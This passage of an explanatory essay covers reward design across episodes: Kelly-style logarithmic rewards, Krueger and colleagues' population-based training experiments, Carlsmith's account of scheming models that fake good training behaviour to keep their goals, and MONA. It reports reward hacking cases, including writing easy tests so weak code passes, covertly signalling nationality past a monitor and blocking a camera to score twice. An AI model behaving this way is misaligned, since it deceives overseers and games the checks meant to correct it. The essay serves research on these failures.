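- A longevity reward counts each distinct set of genes once if any copy is alive, weighted by similarity. A hundred identical copies are worth no more than one.
- A replication reward counts births minus deaths among all agents, weighted by similarity.
- A combined reward counts every living agent, weighted by similarity. This is the per-step reward of Abrantes and colleagues.

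The replication reward is the change in the combined reward from one step to the next, like x − y in the 0-or-10 game. As in that game, the two rewards rank all plans in the same order, as long as the return continues after death. If it stops at death, their rankings can differ, because the combined reward then favours a long life among relatives even when the family isn't growing.

### When growth multiplies

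Rewards that count copies lead the agent to maximise the average number of copies. This average can be misleading when growth is multiplicative. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a bet in which a player starts with 100 and stakes everything on repeated coin tosses. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

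The average outcome of one toss is (150 + 60)/2 = 105, so the mean grows by 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four players have lost money. A typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a player with 50 heads has about 0.52, while the mean is about 13,150, almost all of it from a few enormous fortunes.

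The player can do better by staking only part of the wealth each time:

| Share staked | Growth of the mean per round | Growth of the typical path per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A quarter | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| Half | 2.5% | 0% |
| Everything | 5% | −5.1% |

A player who maximises mean wealth stakes everything, while one who maximises typical growth stakes a quarter of their wealth. Staking a quarter follows the Kelly criterion, a rule from investment theory that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If both players bet on the same 100 tosses, the one who stakes everything finishes ahead only if at least 59 land heads, which has a probability of about 4%. An evolutionary algorithm that ranked the two after a single run would therefore usually keep the cautious player, but one that ranked them by their true mean wealth would keep the player who stakes everything.

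### The Kelly reward

Abrantes and colleagues propose a similar reward for genes as future work. Let r_t be the kinship-weighted number of living agents at step t. The Kelly reward is

log(r_t / r_{t−1})

A family that grows from 4 to 6 gets a reward of the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41, and so does one that grows from 40 to 60. The replication reward would give 2 in the first case and 20 in the second. Since log(r_t / r_{t−1}) equals log r_t − log r_{t−1}, the undiscounted rewards add up to the logarithm of the final size minus that of the starting size. A family that shrinks and then returns to its original size therefore gets a total reward of zero, so this reward doesn't have the flaw of max(0, x − y).

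Logarithms also remove the dependence on the past in the betting game. The plain reward for a win is half the amount staked, which depends on the wealth built up in all earlier rounds. For a player who stakes everything, the logarithmic reward is always 0.41 for heads and −0.51 for tails. The average is −0.05, so a learner can find out from single rounds that the bet is bad. For a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth, the rewards are 0.118 and −0.105, which average 0.006.

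The Kelly reward becomes minus infinity at extinction, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any chance of losing every copy therefore outweighs all possible gains. That may be reasonable, but a learning algorithm can't train on an infinite number, so the designer would need to set a lower limit on the reward. Abrantes and colleagues report no experiments with this reward.

### One long path and many short ones

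Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if its average over many runs at one moment equals its average over time along a single run. The bet is not ergodic, because the average over runs grows while the value in almost every run shrinks.

They also give the example of a delivery robot. A direct route earns 90 points per successful trip but has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. A safe route always earns 80. The direct route looks better when each trip is scored separately, because it averages 89.1 points. But a destroyed robot loses all its later trips, so the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

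The robot and the bet need different fixes. For the robot, it is enough to join the trips into one long episode, as in meta-reinforcement learning, so that each choice gets credit or blame for its effect on later trips. The bet needs a different objective, because even if the rounds are joined, the player's expected wealth at the end is still highest when the player stakes everything. Adding current wealth to the state makes the reward Markovian but doesn't change this.

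Standard learning algorithms don't solve the problem by accident. When researchers trained PPO on the betting game, it learned to stake less than everything, but its players still ended with less than they started with. Baumann and colleagues review three remedies:

- Baumann, Noorani, Price and others (2025) learn a transformation from data, without knowing the rules of the game in advance. They measure how the size of the rewards varies with the total so far, then choose a scale on which the changes are about equally large everywhere. For multiplicative growth, that scale is the logarithm. An agent trained on the transformed changes learned to win the bet.
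- A second method adds the estimated long-run growth rate to the usual objective, with a weight that the designer chooses. It estimates this rate from a geometric mean over a recent stretch of one run.
- A third method makes the agent face the same choice many times within a training episode and updates it on the result of the whole sequence.

All three improved on ordinary training in the betting game, but researchers have tried them only in fairly simple environments. The learned transformation, for example, is the same in every state, but a more complex task might need one that depends on the agent's state and action.

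These methods concern one agent on one long trajectory, so applying them to generations is only an analogy. A family has many members alive at once, and the comparison depends on whether they all face the same conditions. Suppose a family has 1,000 members, and each leaves 1.5 offspring on average in good conditions or 0.6 in bad ones. If conditions vary independently from one member to the next, about half do well and half do badly, and the family grows by about 5%, to about 1,050 members in the next generation. But if a single drought or good season affects everyone, the whole family goes through the same sequence of good and bad conditions, and its typical size shrinks by about 5% a generation. The logarithmic reward suits this shared risk, while the plain count works well for independent risk as long as the family stays large.

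## Unintended incentives across episodes: population-based training

Selection works across many episodes, so adding it to ordinary training can reward behaviour that the designer wanted to leave unrewarded. Population-based training (PBT) is a common way of adding it. PBT trains many learners in parallel, each with its own network weights and its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, the program does three things:

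1. It evaluates every learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights and settings.
3. It changes every learner's settings slightly at random.

Population-based training (PBT) is meant to find good settings during training. Because it copies weights as well as settings, it also selects behaviour. It can therefore train across episodes by accident, whereas Lin and colleagues did so on purpose.

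Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether population-based training (PBT) would reveal a hidden incentive to cause this kind of shift. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news site's recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by changing its readers until they are easier to predict. Changing readers increases reward only later, so a learner trained only on immediate reward should not learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the behaviour would increase reward but training doesn't teach it.

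### A game against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Krueger and colleagues' agent plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

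Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5.

The learner uses a discount factor of 0, so each step is in effect a separate episode, except that the previous action carries over. The agent receives no input, not even its last action, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. The designer wants the agent to care only about immediate reward, so the agent passes the test if it defects and fails if it cooperates.

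### Gradients favour defection, selection favours cooperation

A policy gradient method learns to defect because the previous action is already fixed when the agent chooses. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time, and a single parameter, the log-odds of cooperating, controls its policy. Leaving out the step size, the updates are:

- After a cooperation, cooperating again gives 0 and defecting gives −0.25, which averages −0.125.
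- After a defection, cooperating gives −0.5 and defecting gives +0.25, which also averages −0.125.

Training makes cooperation less likely in both cases. The previous action changes the reward for both choices by the same amount, so it acts like a baseline and doesn't affect the average update.

PBT compares whole learners instead of single actions. A learner that cooperates with probability q was probably about as likely to cooperate one step earlier, so its average reward is about q − 0.5q − 0.5, or 0.5q − 0.5, which rises with q. PBT therefore tends to copy the more cooperative learners, even though each learner's own updates make it less cooperative.

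In the experiments, PBT ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The learners almost never ended up cooperating without PBT, but they often did with it if the population was large and the interval short. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for PBT to copy. With a shorter interval, PBT copies more often, so fewer gradient updates push the learners back towards defection between copies.

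A companion test in supervised learning gave similar results. The program predicted two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other exactly 0 at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but made the next prediction easier. Ordinary training did not produce this behavior, while PBT with a large population often did.

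To check whether PBT's longer time horizon was responsible, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximise the total reward over the interval. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

### Why an interval of one step can be enough

PBT also produced cooperation with an interval of one step, which is harder to explain because selection then depends on a single reward, and defecting always raises that reward by 0.5. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection still favors cooperation because an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated one step ago, which raised its current reward.

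Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. PBT replaces one agent per step, and the agents don't learn between steps. They describe how the example begins, and the remaining steps in the table follow from the same rules.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
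| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of agent 2, so nothing changes |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of another cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

A new defector does well for one step because it benefits from earlier cooperation. After that, its own defections lower its rewards, and PBT replaces it.

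With an interval of one step, a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 on its first step, so PBT replaces it before it can benefit. This interval can therefore preserve existing cooperation, but a single cooperator cannot spread. In the experiments, the starting policies were random, so about half leaned towards cooperation. With an interval of two steps, a lone cooperator would end the interval with a reward of 0 and the defectors with −0.5, so PBT would copy the cooperator.

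### Q-learning can cooperate without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues found that correlation can mislead Q-learning even without PBT. Their agent estimated each action's value as the average of all the immediate rewards that had followed it. It chose the action with the higher estimate, but acted at random 10% of the time.

If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so most cooperations follow cooperation and earn 0, while many defections follow defection and earn −0.5.

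In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. When it defected after cooperating, it earned 0.5, which made defection look better. If it then kept defecting, it earned −0.5 each time until cooperation looked better again. In runs like these, the agent's estimates of the value of cooperating and of defecting both stayed close to −0.07. An agent with that average reward must cooperate 86% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.86 − 0.5 = −0.07.

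The effect was fragile. In a set of 30 runs that included the original five, only ten agents cooperated most of the time. Krueger and colleagues had given each agent an artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5, and had set its previous action to cooperation. Without this start, every agent learned to defect. But where agents did learn to cooperate, the cooperation persisted when the runs were extended from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

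### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on an article. Seeing an article at the top makes that type of reader more interested in its topic. Readers who like the top article also become more likely to return.

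The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The experiment used 20 of them, each with its own copy of the readership, and ran 20 times with PBT and 20 times without. PBT copied the more accurate recommenders every ten steps.

With PBT, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience. Greater accuracy alone might explain the larger changes in readers, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT had changed their readers more at accuracies above 60%, but less at low accuracy.

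The simulation's rules make these readers change, so the experiment can't show how much a real recommender would affect its audience. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers, and on that mix changing faster than the readers' interests did.

### Swapping environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 0.5 reward, but the next learner in that copy receives the extra 1. Whether a learner receives this extra reward no longer depends on its own policy, so defectors average 0.5 more reward than cooperators, and PBT copies the defectors. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy during that interval.

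This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training in the game, and it stopped every Q-learning agent from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the changes that PBT caused, and without PBT, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this task, because the copies of the readership become different over time and the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. Context swapping needs interchangeable environments, but here the learners made the environments different by influencing the readers, which is the behavior swapping was meant to discourage.

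The learners in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter, so how often they failed is weak evidence about today's much larger models. The study is mainly useful for showing that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee that training ignores later rewards.

### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses these results to separate two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designer finds natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training pressures a model to optimise. If training lasts from January to July, nothing that happens afterwards can affect the updates, so the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, though it may be much shorter.

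The episode a designer has in mind can easily differ from the incentivized episode. A language model learns to predict text one token at a time, so a designer might call each prediction an episode. But as Carlsmith understands it, training also rewards the model for processing the current token in ways that help it predict later ones, so the incentivized episode is longer than one prediction.

An outer loop can have the same effect. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft and learn from every game. The designer then keeps the agent that does best in the last game. If an agent can sacrifice an early game to do better in the last, this selection favours agents that make the sacrifice, even if the learning algorithm treats every game separately. Researchers create a similar pressure when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith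 expects these outer loops to be weaker than gradient descent in many cases, because gradient descent changes the model directly.

His own version of the prisoner's dilemma has higher stakes. Each day, an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. He believes a plain policy gradient learns to take the point, but he is not certain. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of starting the day with a gift of 10 points. On days when it does, even cooperating earns more than the agent expected, so training might reinforce cooperation.

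We can resolve this doubt for a plain policy gradient by calculating its updates in Krueger and colleagues' game. On a day with a gift, cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns 11, so trying either action makes it more likely, but the increase is larger for defecting. On a day without a gift, both actions earn less than expected, so trying either makes it less likely, and the decrease is larger for cooperating. The average update therefore favours defection on both kinds of day. Q-learning lacks this protection because it averages rewards over its whole history, during which the agent's actions and the gifts may have been correlated.

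### A flaw in the objective or in what the model learns

A model may come to care about later episodes even if training puts no pressure on it to do so. In 2019, commenters on Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post about AI systems that only answer questions, distinguished this case from the one where training does create that pressure.

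A commenter named Ofer described an algorithm that keeps a model unchanged after a successful episode and randomizes all its weights after a failed one. The algorithm checks only the latest episode, but a model with a 90% success rate lasts ten episodes on average, while one with a 99% success rate lasts 100. Over a long run, the algorithm is therefore likely to end up with a model that keeps succeeding, possibly by using each episode to make the next one easier.

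Dai replied that gradient descent works differently. If a change to the model's weights makes the current episode worse but improves later ones, the gradient from the current episode points away from that change. Ofer agreed, but said his argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, then distinguished two kinds of failure. If PBT produces a model whose goal extends to later episodes, the training objective is at fault because PBT rewards performance across episodes. Hubinger called this a failure of outer alignment. If ordinary training produces such a model, the objective may be correct but the model has learned a different goal, which he called a failure of inner alignment. Context swapping addresses only the first kind, since it changes what selection rewards.

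Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, added that most common algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly, but he knew of no mechanical test for whether a new algorithm does. He suggested asking whether training is more likely to produce a policy if that policy leads to high rewards in future episodes. This is clearly true of Ofer's algorithm, but he saw no obvious mechanism that would make it true of ordinary reinforcement learning.

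### Would ordinary training remove an interest in later episodes?

Dai expected that it would. A model's weights probably include some that control how far ahead it plans, so gradient descent could keep shortening that horizon until the model optimised only for the current episode. In Carlsmith's example of this pressure, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem but spends them writing a letter to urge the world to solve it within the next century. The letter may make an eventual solution more likely, but the model fails the task, and training penalises it.

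However, training can penalise an interest in the future only when that interest lowers the current reward. Suppose a model earns reward for collecting coins, and nothing it does affects later episodes. "Collect coins in this episode" and "collect coins forever" then lead to the same actions and reward. Reward therefore doesn't make the gradient favour either goal, so the outcome depends on which one the model learns more easily.

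An agent might learn the longer-term goal for several reasons. *Non-myopia stories*, an undated essay that collects arguments on this question, suggests that a goal without an end date is simpler than one with a deadline. It also points out that language models learn to imitate people, who often have long-term plans. Hubinger argued that an agent trained to value future rewards within an episode would most naturally keep valuing future rewards after the episode ends, especially if its actions in the real world affected later episodes.

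Carlsmith adds that a model may not measure time as its designers do. It might learn to finish a task within a certain number of steps or words, and that limit may not match the calendar time covered by its training. But he is sceptical that a model will adopt long-term goals once it reflects on what it wants. Many thoughtful people choose short-term goals, and he warns that researchers who care about the distant future may too readily expect AI systems to care about it too.

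Developers can try to settle the matter during training by making the coin collector choose between coins now and more coins in a later episode, and penalising it if it chooses the later coins. Carlsmith thinks this could work well while the model knows little about its own training. A model that cares about later episodes and understands the training process might still take the coins now, to prevent training from changing its goal and so be able to pursue more coins later. It would then behave the same as a model that cares only about the current episode.

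Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He personally estimates about a 25% chance of this if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its training. His estimate depends on much more than the length of the incentivized episode. Krueger and colleagues' results can't settle how likely scheming is, because their learners had no way to represent a long-term goal. The results show what selection can reward, which is relevant to Hubinger's first kind of failure but not his second.

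### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Some researchers make the incentivized episode shorter than the task itself. In Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' *MONA* (2025), the purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent uses several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would reject. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent learns only from

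immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent gets no credit for rewards at later steps, as if its discount factor were 0. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks:

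- In the programming task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- In the loan task, a language model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary without alerting a monitor. With MONA, nationality didn't affect its decisions.
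- In a grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. An agent with a long horizon used one box to block the camera and then scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decision of a separate, fixed model that read the summary, the agent again learned to signal nationality, because the tone influenced that model too. Basing approval on a prediction is safer because the overseer approves a step only if they can see how it would help. Carlsmith likewise excludes predictions from his definition of the incentivized episode, but notes that a supervisor with perfect foresight would give the same training signal as one who waited for the results. Training with a short incentivized episode can therefore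 still produce long-term behaviour, but how well it does so depends on the supervisor's forecasts.

This limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. MONA also doesn't prevent harmful plans that take only one step, and although it removes an incentive, it doesn't guarantee that the model has no long-term goals from other sources.

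Krueger and colleagues' learners also had a discount factor of 0, but PBT still selected those that sacrificed immediate reward for later reward. This suggests that developers could bring back the incentive MONA removes if they trained many agents with MONA and kept the ones with the best results over the whole task.
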